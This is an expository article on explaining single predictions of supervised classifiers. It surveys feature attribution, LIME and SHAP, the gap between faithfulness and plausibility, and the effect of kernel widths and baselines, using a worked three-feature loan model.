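# Methods for Explaining Single Predictions of Supervised Classifiers

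## What it means to explain one prediction

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a label to an input. For example, it may label an email as spam or not spam, a scanned numeral as one of ten digits, or a loan application as "grant" or "refuse". Most classifiers come from supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers fit a large set of correctly labeled examples. The finished program may predict very well without showing why it made a given prediction. A local explanation tries to give the reasons for a single prediction, such as what in a particular loan application led to its refusal.

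People want explanations for some predictions more than others. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, note that an applicant who gets a loan will probably never want a detailed explanation, while one who is refused will. They also note that some software doesn't need to be explained. Aircraft collision avoidance systems have run for years without giving reasons, because engineers can state precisely what the systems must do and check whether they do it. Explanations matter more when the goal is hard to specify. For example, a tool that predicts reoffending should be fair, but nobody knows how to capture fairness fully in a formula.

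### Scores and decisions

Supervised learning starts from a training set of pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of features, the facts that describe one case, and each y is the correct answer for that case. The algorithm looks for a function that turns each x into its y with as little error as possible. If y is a quantity, such as a house price, the task is regression; if y is a label, it is classification. (Models trained without any labels also exist, and bring troubles of their own.)

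The function inside a classifier usually produces a score for each possible label, rather than a label itself. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) defines a classifier as a mapping from the features to these scores, each between 0 and 1. In some classifiers the scores add up to 1 and work as probabilities, while in others they only grade or rank the labels. A decision needs one more step, typically a threshold, such as refusing if the score for refusal is 0.5 or more. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, gives a weather example: the chance of rain tomorrow is a score, and whether to take an umbrella is a decision.

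A fact can change the score without changing the decision. If a new bank account raises an applicant's refusal score from 0.7 to 0.9, it is part of the reason for the higher score but not for the refusal, because the applicant would have been refused at 0.7 anyway. An explanation therefore has to be about either the score or the decision.

### One case or the whole model

The instance is the single input whose prediction needs explaining. A local explanation covers only that instance, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. Du, Liu and Hu (2018) write in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* that global explanations help people trust a model and local explanations help them trust a prediction.

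A global explanation can be a fair summary of a classifier and still be wrong about one of its predictions. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using 2,000 compounds described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then computed a local explanation for each of 4,512 other compounds. Over the whole test set, having an epoxide group (a small ring with an oxygen atom in it) pushed the prediction towards "causes mutations", but for nearly all the steroids with an epoxide group the effect was just below zero. This agrees with what toxicologists had reported in 1983, that epoxide groups do not make steroids mutagenic.

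Some models need little explaining because they are simple by design. Anyone can follow a decision tree of three questions from top to bottom and see how it reached its prediction. But *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, would call only very short trees and linear formulas with very few terms entirely interpretable, if even those. Most models in serious use are black boxes, either because their owners keep the workings hidden or because they are too complex to follow. A neural network, for example, may carry out millions of multiplications for one prediction.

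Post-hoc methods explain such a model after training, without changing it. According to Du and colleagues, a model that is simple by design can be explained without distortion but may predict less well, while a post-hoc method preserves the model's accuracy but can only approximate the reasons for its predictions. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, classify most explanation methods as post-hoc and warn that the resulting explanations may not reflect the true grounds of the prediction. Whether to accept this trade-off when lives or liberty are at stake is a separate dispute.

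Post-hoc methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method needs only the inputs and outputs. It feeds the model perturbations, which are altered copies of the instance, and records how the output changes. A model-specific method uses the model's internals, such as the slopes inside a neural network. This often makes it much faster, but it works only on models that have those internals, and a decision tree has no slopes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argue that model-agnostic methods also have a practical advantage, because when a company replaces its model with a better one of another type, users can keep the style of explanation they already know. The distinction between the two kinds is not sharp. *Methods Overview* points out that, for a linear formula, multiplying each feature by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data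 gives exactly the same numbers as a famous model-agnostic method.

### Five things an explanation can look like

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) groups explanation methods by what the user receives, which is the easiest introduction to the field. Five types of output cover the main local methods. The rule and the film review below come from that survey, and the flu diagnosis comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The cat and the old loan files are hypothetical.

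| Type of output | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Signed feature scores | Prediction "flu": sneezing and headache count for it, the lack of fatigue counts against it |
| Heat map | A photograph with the label "cat": red over the ears and whiskers, blue over the sofa |
| If-then rule | If education is college or lower, then income is at most 50k |
| Changed instance | "The movie is not that bad" gets "positive"; "The movie is that bad" gets "negative" |
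| List of training examples | This refusal owes most to loan files 212, 87 and 1045, all of which ended in default |

The most common type of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each feature a positive or negative score for its part in the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko open with a passenger on the Titanic. Their model gives her a 67% chance of survival, while the figure for passengers in general was 32%. Being female is the only fact that raises her chance. Travelling third class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it slightly. The scores can't be interpreted without the 32%, because they account for the difference between 32% and 67%. Every attribution needs a starting point like this, usually called a baseline, which is the input or set of inputs that stands for the features being absent.

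A heat map is the same thing for images, with one number per pixel or patch, shown as a colour. Rules and changed instances concern the decision more than the score and usually mention only a few features. A changed instance is better known as a counterfactual. In the film review, removing the single word "not" reverses the label. A list of training examples traces the prediction back to the data the model learned from, without referring to features.

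### Convincing and correct

An explanation can convince everyone who reads it and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Much of the literature conflates the two. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the sensible-looking reasons beside it, and takes them for the model's real reasons.

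Conversely, an explanation can be useful when it describes the model correctly but looks wrong to an expert. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. If a model uses that correlation, an explanation that lists the ID number among the main reasons will look absurd to any doctor. But it will be correct, and the hospital needs to know that the model uses the ID number before relying on it.

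Asking people whether an explanation seems good therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Even if people work better with explanations than without, that doesn't show that the explanations match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would do better as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

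They also think that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses some of it. Faithfulness therefore comes in degrees, which are hard to measure. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies, the proxies rest on different assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model.

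### Where the methods came from

By 2008 several researchers were explaining single predictions by hiding a feature and measuring how far the output moved. In December 2009 Baehrens and colleagues proposed using the gradient, the slope of the predicted probability in the direction of each feature, taken at the instance. In January 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed using the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players in a game. Researchers then began explaining neural networks for images. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, review this work, from the first gradient heat maps of 2013 to a 2015 method that passes relevance backwards through the network. Research surged in 2016 and 2017. Ribeiro and colleagues released LIME in February 2016. That November *An unexpected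 unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended Štrumbelj and Kononenko's work to a wide variety of methods, and the following May *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) presented the result as SHAP. Also in May 2017, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI. Around the same time, companies were preparing for a European data protection law that, on some readings, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

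### A loan model with a puzzle in it

The oldest of these ideas, hiding one feature at a time, sounds like common sense. A very small model is enough to break it. Let a lender's classifier look at three facts, each of them 1 if true and 0 if not: x1 is a recent missed payment, x2 is high debt, and x3 is a new account. The score for refusal is

f = 0.1 + 0.6 · min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.2 · x3

and the lender refuses at 0.5 or more. The middle term is an "or". It adds 0.6 if there is a missed payment or high debt, and having both adds nothing further. With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible applicants.

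| Missed payment (x1) | High debt (x2) | New account (x3) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | grant |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | grant |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | refuse |

Nobody needs help to understand this model, and that is its use: one can hold any explanation of it against the formula.

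We want to explain the score of 0.9 for the applicant in the last row, who has all three marks on file. The baseline is the empty file in the first row, which scores 0.1, so the difference to explain is 0.8. We can measure the effect of each fact by removing it from the full file while keeping the other two. Removing the missed payment gives (0,1,1), which still scores 0.9, so the effect is 0. Removing the high debt gives (1,0,1), which also scores 0.9, so the effect is again 0. Removing the new account lowers the score to 0.7, an effect of 0.2.

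As an explanation, this is close to backwards. Either a missed payment or high debt is enough on its own for refusal, yet both appear irrelevant. The new account, which could never get anyone refused by itself, appears to be the only thing that matters. The three effects also sum to only 0.2, which leaves 0.6 of the 0.8 difference between the score and the baseline's score unaccounted for. Many later methods require attributions to sum to this difference, a property called completeness (Shrikumar and colleagues call it "summation-to-delta").

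It went missing because either of the two serious facts, the missed payment or the high debt, is enough to hold the middle term at its full 0.6, so removing only one leaves that term unchanged. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the logical expression "1 or 1". The answer is still 1 when either value is hidden, so by this test neither value affects the answer.

Removing features one at a time has trouble with redundant features, but not with all features that act in combination. In *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, Robnik-Šikonja (2018) works through a case where the label depends on whether an odd or even number of three features equal 1. No feature can substitute for another, so the model can only guess when any of the three is hidden. One-at-a-time removal correctly marks all three as important and gives a fourth, irrelevant feature a value of 0.

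Averaging the score over the values a feature might have had, as Robnik-Šikonja does, instead of setting the feature to 0 does not solve the problem in the loan example. With high debt on file, the score is 0.9 whether or not there was a missed payment, so any average of the two scores is also 0.9. Gradients fail too. If the features could vary smoothly, a small change in x1 or x2 at (1,1,1) would leave their sum above 1 and the score unchanged, so the gradient is 0, 0 and 0.2, the same three numbers as before. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this shape to show that perturbation and gradients both fail on it, and Baehrens and colleagues had already conceded that their method gives no meaningful explanation where the model's output is flat.

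One could also add each fact by itself to the empty file. A missed payment raises the score by 0.6, high debt by 0.6, and a new account by 0.2. This method gives credit to both serious facts, but the total is 1.4, which exceeds 0.8 by 0.6, the same amount by which removal fell short.

The dependence shows only when both facts are removed at once, which lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 and gets the applicant the loan. Testing features in groups takes a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with each feature, from eight for this lender to more than a billion for a file with thirty entries. Even when all eight scores are known, the missed payment and the high debt jointly account for the 0.6 drop, and dividing it between them requires a rule that the formula does not contain.

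## LIME: fitting a simple model around the instance

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, tests features in groups without testing every group. It perturbs the instance by switching off random combinations of features, runs the black box on each perturbed version, and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues reasoned that a simple formula may approximate a complicated model well enough near a single instance, even though it can't do so everywhere.

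### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first rewrites the instance as a list of parts that a person can recognise, each either on or off. The parts are words in a text, and patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, in an image. The classifier itself may use quite different features. One of the classifiers in the original paper turned each product review into an average of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no readable meaning, and LIME could still explain its predictions in terms of the review's words.

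Numeric features need an extra step because a value such as income can't be on or off. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the usual solution. LIME divides each numeric feature into four bins with equal shares of the training data, and counts the feature as on when a perturbation falls into the same bin as the instance. The explanation is then about having an income in a certain range rather than income itself.

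In the instance itself every part is on. LIME draws perturbations with some parts off, deleting the words or greying out the patches, and records the black box's score for each. Perturbations close to the instance count for more in the fit. The weight of a perturbation z is

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is its distance from the instance and σ, the kernel width, controls how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. A small σ means that only near-copies of the instance matter.

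The formula that imitates the black box, the surrogate model g, is usually linear: it starts from a constant and adds one coefficient for each part that is on. LIME picks the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

f(z) is the black box's score for the perturbation, z′ is the same perturbation written as ones and zeros, and g(z′) is the surrogate's estimate of the score. L adds up the surrogate's squared errors, weighting errors near the instance most heavily. Ω penalizes complexity to keep the explanation short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for formulas with at most K features and to infinity for longer ones. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they choose K features with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks many coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those features by weighted least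 squares.

For one photograph, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a score of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. LIME highlighted a separate set of patches for each label. The guitar was acoustic, but the patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. That explanation took about ten minutes in 2016. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) reports four to five seconds per image for a later version of the same network on a data-centre graphics processor.

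Some model behaviour can't be explained by the presence or absence of parts of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so no set of patches can represent it.

### The loan applicant again

The lender's three facts are already on or off, so we can query the classifier on all eight combinations and skip the random sampling. We can also drop the penalty Ω, since three coefficients are easy to read. With Euclidean distance, D² is the number of features that are off, so a sample with k features off has weight w^k, where w = exp(−1/σ²).

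Tan, Tian and Li (2023) proved in *GLIME* that weighting the samples in this way gives the same fit as leaving them unweighted and switching each feature off independently with probability w/(1+w). The coefficient of the missed payment is then the average amount by which switching it on raises the score. Switching it on raises the score by 0.6 when high debt is off and has no effect when high debt is on, so the coefficient is 0.6w/(1+w). High debt has the same coefficient. The new account adds 0.2 whatever else is on file, so its coefficient is 0.2 at every kernel width.

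| Missed payment | High debt | New account | Model's score | Surrogate at w = 1 | Weight at w = 0.25 | Surrogate at w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
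| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

At w = 1 all eight samples count equally, and the coefficients are 0.3 for the missed payment, 0.3 for high debt and 0.2 for the new account. Both serious facts now outrank the minor one, which corrects the ranking from one-at-a-time removal. Below w = 0.5 the new account ranks first again. At w = 0.25, for example, the coefficients are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.2. As w approaches zero, only samples with at most one feature off affect the fit, and the coefficients approach the 0, 0 and 0.2 that removal gave.

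Each fit is the best linear formula for its own neighbourhood, but neither describes the model well. At w = 1 the surrogate gives our applicant 1.05, although the model's score is 0.9 and no score can exceed 1. It misses the other seven scores by 0.15 as well. At w = 0.25 it comes close for the applicant but gives 0.68 to someone whose only mark is a new account. The lender's model scores that person at 0.3 and grants the loan. LIME's objective doesn't require completeness, so the coefficients need not sum to the difference from the baseline. They happen to do so at w = 1, where they sum to 0.8, but at w = 0.25 they sum to 0.44.

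Garreau and von Luxburg showed that in the version of LIME for columns of numbers, the surrogate generally does not match the black box's score at the instance, even when the black box is linear, because binning the numbers discards information. The "or" in the lender's formula, which no linear surrogate can reproduce, is therefore not the only possible cause of the mismatch.

### The original experiments

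To test whether LIME identifies the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each prediction to at most ten words so that they knew which words mattered. They then had LIME pick ten words for each test review. On average, it recovered over 90% of the words the models used. A rival procedure, which kept deleting the most influential word until the prediction changed, did badly on the decision trees because changing one word often had no effect, as in the loan puzzle. The test measured only which words LIME picked, not whether the sizes of their coefficients are meaningful.

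The next experiments used a classifier that sorted posts from internet newsgroups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94.0% accuracy on test posts from the same collection. LIME's explanations featured words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on a new set of web pages, 819 about each subject. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words by hand, scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have meant choosing the one that did worse on the web pages.

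The team then recruited online workers with no training in machine learning, 100 for each experimental condition. Each worker saw six documents with six explanatory words per classifier and chose the classifier that would do better in the real world. Workers did this well in every condition, and better with LIME than with the word-deletion procedure. In a follow-up, ten workers marked words that the bad classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it once for each worker. New workers repeated the exercise on the retrained classifiers, and the last round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know that the pages existed. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

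In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" if the background was snowy or light at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and answered questions about the classifier. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

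| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the design is weak. The same people answered twice, so part of the change may come from looking again and being asked the same question again. Because the fault was planted, the study can't measure how often LIME would lead people to distrust a sound classifier. It does show that an explanation can make an obvious fault visible to people who know what such faults look like. Later user trials would have to test whether this holds under less favorable conditions.

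### Different runs, different explanations

Because LIME draws its samples at random, a second run on the same instance can give a different explanation. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built artificial data in which a decision tree divided the cases into six groups, with three of eight features mattering in each group. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group, recording the top three features each time. These features varied between runs, and in some groups LIME mostly picked the features that divided the data as a whole and missed the ones that mattered locally. When the researchers drew the samples ten times closer to one of these cases, LIME picked the local features. On a model that imitated COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, however, LIME repeatedly picked the same features.

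Tan and colleagues traced much of the trouble in images to the sample weights. For a picture with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, which they give as LIME's default for images, a typical random sample has half its patches off and gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample with a single patch off gets only about 10⁻⁷, and the chance of drawing a sample with at most one patch off is about 1 in 50,000. LIME's standard software also includes a small penalty on large coefficients. Because nearly every sample has almost no weight, this penalty dominates the fit and pushes all the coefficients towards zero, which leaves their order to chance. In their tests with more than 2,000 samples per explanation, the top 20 patches from two runs had an overlap of about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

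GLIME's fix follows from the equivalence used in the loan example. It switches each feature on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and counts every sample fully, whereas LIME draws samples from everywhere and then discounts most of them. GLIME converges to the same explanation as LIME and is stable with 200 to 400 samples.

How bad the problem looks in practice depends on the measure. Lindl and colleagues ran default LIME ten times on each of 100 images and found an agreement of 0.889, where 1 is again the maximum. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure, because they compared the ranking of ten leading patches rather than the overlap between sets of 20, and they explained a different network.

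Other repairs remove the randomness or reduce its effect. DLIME replaces the random samples with real training cases from a cluster near the instance. Saini and Prasad (2021) write in *Select Wisely and Explain* that this requires access to the training data, and that clusters of very unequal size make the surrogate less accurate. S-LIME uses statistical tests to decide how many samples are enough, which takes considerable computation. BayLIME combines the samples with prior knowledge about which features matter. Saini and Prasad's own method chooses each new sample where the surrogate is most uncertain, while keeping it near the instance. They report that its explanations are more stable than those of LIME or BayLIME.

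A stable explanation can still be wrong. At w = 0.25, the loan example involves no randomness, so every run puts the new account first.

### Choosing the kernel width

The kernel width is a more serious problem than the random variation, because taking more samples doesn't fix it. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features in the data that had no effect. The first two features are equally important by construction, but with a width of 1, LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished. Their analysis shows that for linear models the coefficients are proportional to the model's slopes, so features with no effect get zero. But the factor of proportionality differs between features and depends on the width, and for some widths it is zero. They advise against reading much into the size of a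 coefficient.

The choice of bins can cause similar artifacts. In a follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg describe a linear model for which dividing each column into five bins instead of four brings all of LIME's coefficients close to zero.

As the width grows, explanations become more stable but the surrogate fits the black box less well. *OptiLIME* (2020) lets the user decide how good a fit to require, then picks the width automatically. The user still has to choose the trade-off, and *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) still found no widely accepted criterion for real data, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression but replaces the distance weights with a fixed formula that has no width.

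The kernel widths in use differ widely. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. For the lender's three facts that is about 1.3, so the formula above gives w ≈ 0.55 and nearly equal coefficients of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.20. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1. Its samples vary continuously, so the two widths aren't strictly comparable, but on the lender's on/off facts a width of 0.1 would fully reproduce the failure of one-at-a-time removal.

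Some researchers have instead changed the form of the surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* fits a nonlinear formula to samples drawn close to the instance, and gets lower and less variable errors than LIME on a diabetes and a wine data set. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree. A tree suits the loan example because it could reproduce the "or" exactly by checking for a missed payment and, if there is none, checking for high debt. However, more flexible surrogates are harder to read, and a sufficiently flexible one would itself need explaining.

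### Unrealistic samples

A photograph with grey patches or a sentence with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the black box's score for it may be a poor guide to how the model treats real inputs. Tables have the same problem, though it is harder to see. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, so a sample may combine values that never occur together. Saini and Prasad note that unrealistic samples also leave LIME open to deception, because the maker of a biased model can train it to appear unbiased on those samples.

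For images, the choice of filling for the hidden patches matters. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fillings, including black, the average colour of the patch and the average colour of its neighbours, on a photograph that the network had labelled "band-aid". LIME did not rank the patch containing the band-aid first with any of them. A simple filling fails if it resembles what it covers, or if the outline of the patch reveals the object.

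Their alternative, LILI, uses an inpainting network, which fills a hole in a picture with plausible content. When the fruit was masked in a picture of rose hips, the network initially rebuilt it from slivers of colour left around the edge of the mask, so the researchers widened the masks by a few pixels. The resulting samples were much more realistic than those of ordinary LIME, scoring 6.7 against 30.5 on a standard measure of distance from real photographs. The explanations improved less. To test them, the researchers cropped each picture to the highlighted region and checked whether the classifier still recognised the object. Over 100 images, LILI averaged −1.82 and LIME −1.63, where lower is better. LILI also took nearly three times as long and was slightly less stable.

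To explain predictions about text, LIME deletes words from the input. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a large language model fill the gaps so that each sample is a fluent sentence. Each explanation uses 20 samples, half meant to keep the original label and half meant to reverse it. They tested the method on 150 sentences by comparing its explanations with the words people had marked as important, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On film reviews, LIME-LLM scored 0.681 and LIME 0.510. On ungrammatical sentences, LIME-LLM scored 0.598 and LIME 0.255, which means that LIME tended to rank the marked words below the others.

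These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because agreement with human highlighting measures only plausibility. The method also prioritizes masking words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, so some of the agreement may come from the language model's estimate of which words matter rather than from the classifier being explained.

Realistic fillings also change what an explanation means. A coefficient then compares the original patch with the content an inpainting network generates for that area, instead of with a grey patch. This comparison is closer to real inputs, but it depends on another black box.

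### Too many repairs to choose from

By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) collects nearly fifty variants, including versions for sound, heart signals and graphs, and Anchors, which gives rules instead of coefficients. It sorts them by the problem each one addresses. These problems include instability, poor fit, samples that aren't local enough, explanations that users find hard to read, and slow computation. Fixing one problem can make another worse. LILI's explanations, for example, are less stable and take longer to produce.

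Knab and colleagues could find no public code for about half of the variants. Partly for that reason, many papers compare their own version only with plain LIME, and the few that include other variants mostly choose S-LIME or BayLIME, whose code is available. Papers also use different measures. Tan and colleagues also asked ten people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. On images that the network had classified wrongly, GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33, but such ratings show only what people find helpful. Two variants that each beat plain LIME on a different measure cannot be ranked against each other. The best-supported improvement today is probably to draw the samples near the instance, then repeat the explanation at several kernel widths and check whether the feature ranking holds.

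## SHAP: dividing the score among the features

LIME's user has to choose a kernel width, and in the loan example that choice determines which fact ranks first. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) replaces this choice with Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing joint proceeds among players. It treats the features as the players and the difference between the instance's score and the baseline's score as the proceeds.

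### Averaging over every order

The applicant's three facts can be added to an empty file one at a time in six possible orders. Whichever of the two serious facts is added first raises the score by 0.6, and the other then adds nothing. The new account adds 0.2 regardless of the order. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all possible orders.

| Order of entry | Missed payment adds | High debt adds | New account adds |
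|---|---|---|---|
| payment, debt, account | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| payment, account, debt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| account, payment, debt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| debt, payment, account | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| debt, account, payment | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| account, debt, payment | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two serious facts share the 0.6 equally, and the three values sum to 0.8, so completeness holds.

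Listing orders soon becomes impractical, and the usual formula works with groups instead. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the group S are present. With M features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the group. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For the missed payment there are four such groups: nothing (a third of the orders), high debt alone (a sixth), the new account alone (a sixth) and both (a third). It adds 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0 to them, which again averages 0.3.

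Because SHAP values are averages, they don't reveal the "or" in our lender's rule. A different lender who added 0.3 for a missed payment and 0.3 for high debt would produce the same three values. Clearing the missed payment would lower that lender's score to 0.6 but leave our lender's at 0.9. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) describes the Shapley interaction index, which measures how much two features add together beyond what each adds alone, averaged over the groups they could join. For the missed payment and high debt, the index is −0.6 for our lender and would be 0 for the other. A negative index means that the features are partly redundant.

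### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted a reason to prefer this division to others. They considered all explanations that consist of a constant plus one number for each feature present, including LIME's linear surrogates, and required three properties. Local accuracy is their name for completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the instance gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its number must not go down.

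The Shapley values are the only numbers that have all three properties. The proof adapts results from game theory, chiefly one that Young published in 1985. Any method in the class that gives other numbers must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency. In the loan example, LIME at w = 0.25 violates local accuracy.

The theorem proves less than its wide use suggests. It assumes a fixed definition, v, of the model's score when some features are absent, so it determines how to divide v but not which v to choose. It also covers only explanations that give each feature one number, and no such explanation can express the "or". People have to judge whether the three properties are the ones that matter to a refused applicant, because no proof can establish this.

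### The baseline changes the ranking

So far, an absent fact has been a 0 in the file. SHAP more often treats an absent fact as unknown and averages the score over its possible values. If all eight possible files are equally common, the average score is 0.65, and the explanation has to account for the difference between 0.65 and 0.9.

| Baseline | Starting score | Missed payment | High debt | New account | Final score |
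|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average of all eight files | 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The new account now ranks first. Six of the eight files contain a missed payment or high debt, so the starting score already includes 0.45 of the 0.6. Learning of the missed payment raises the average score by only 0.15 if we know nothing about the applicant's debt, and by nothing if we already know it is high. SHAP averages these two cases, so the missed payment gets 0.075. A new account appears on only half the files, so learning of it adds 0.1 regardless of what else we know.

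Both rows are correct Shapley values with all three properties, but they explain different gaps because they use different baselines. The first explains why the applicant scored 0.9 rather than 0.1, the score of a clean file, and the second why the score was 0.9 rather than the average of 0.65. The average is a poor baseline for a refused applicant here, because the lender would also refuse a score of 0.65, which is above its threshold of 0.5. Someone who asks "why was I refused?" probably wants a comparison with a person who got the loan.

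### When features go together

Averaging over unknown features also requires choosing how to fill them in. Independent averaging draws them from the data without regard to the known features, while conditional averaging draws them only from cases that match the known features. The two methods agree when the features are independent of each other, as in the eight equally common files, but can differ when features are correlated.

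Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional averages and then offered two optional simplifications. The first assumes that the features are independent, so the unknown features can be averaged without regard to the values of the known ones. The second also assumes that the model is linear, so each unknown feature can be replaced with its average value.

To see the difference, suppose the lender's files also record whether the applicant has a new phone number, and that in the data, applicants have a new number exactly when their account is new. The lender's formula does not use the phone number.

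| Averaging | Missed payment | High debt | New account | New phone number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under conditional averaging, knowing the phone number is as informative as knowing about the account, so the two share the 0.1. The new account falls from first place to joint last, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

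The argument for independent averaging is that it correctly gives the phone number an attribution of 0, since the lender's formula never uses it. But the method has to score files that combine a new account with an old phone number, and no such files exist. The lender's formula gives these files sensible scores, but a black box may give them arbitrary ones, the same problem that unrealistic samples cause in LIME.

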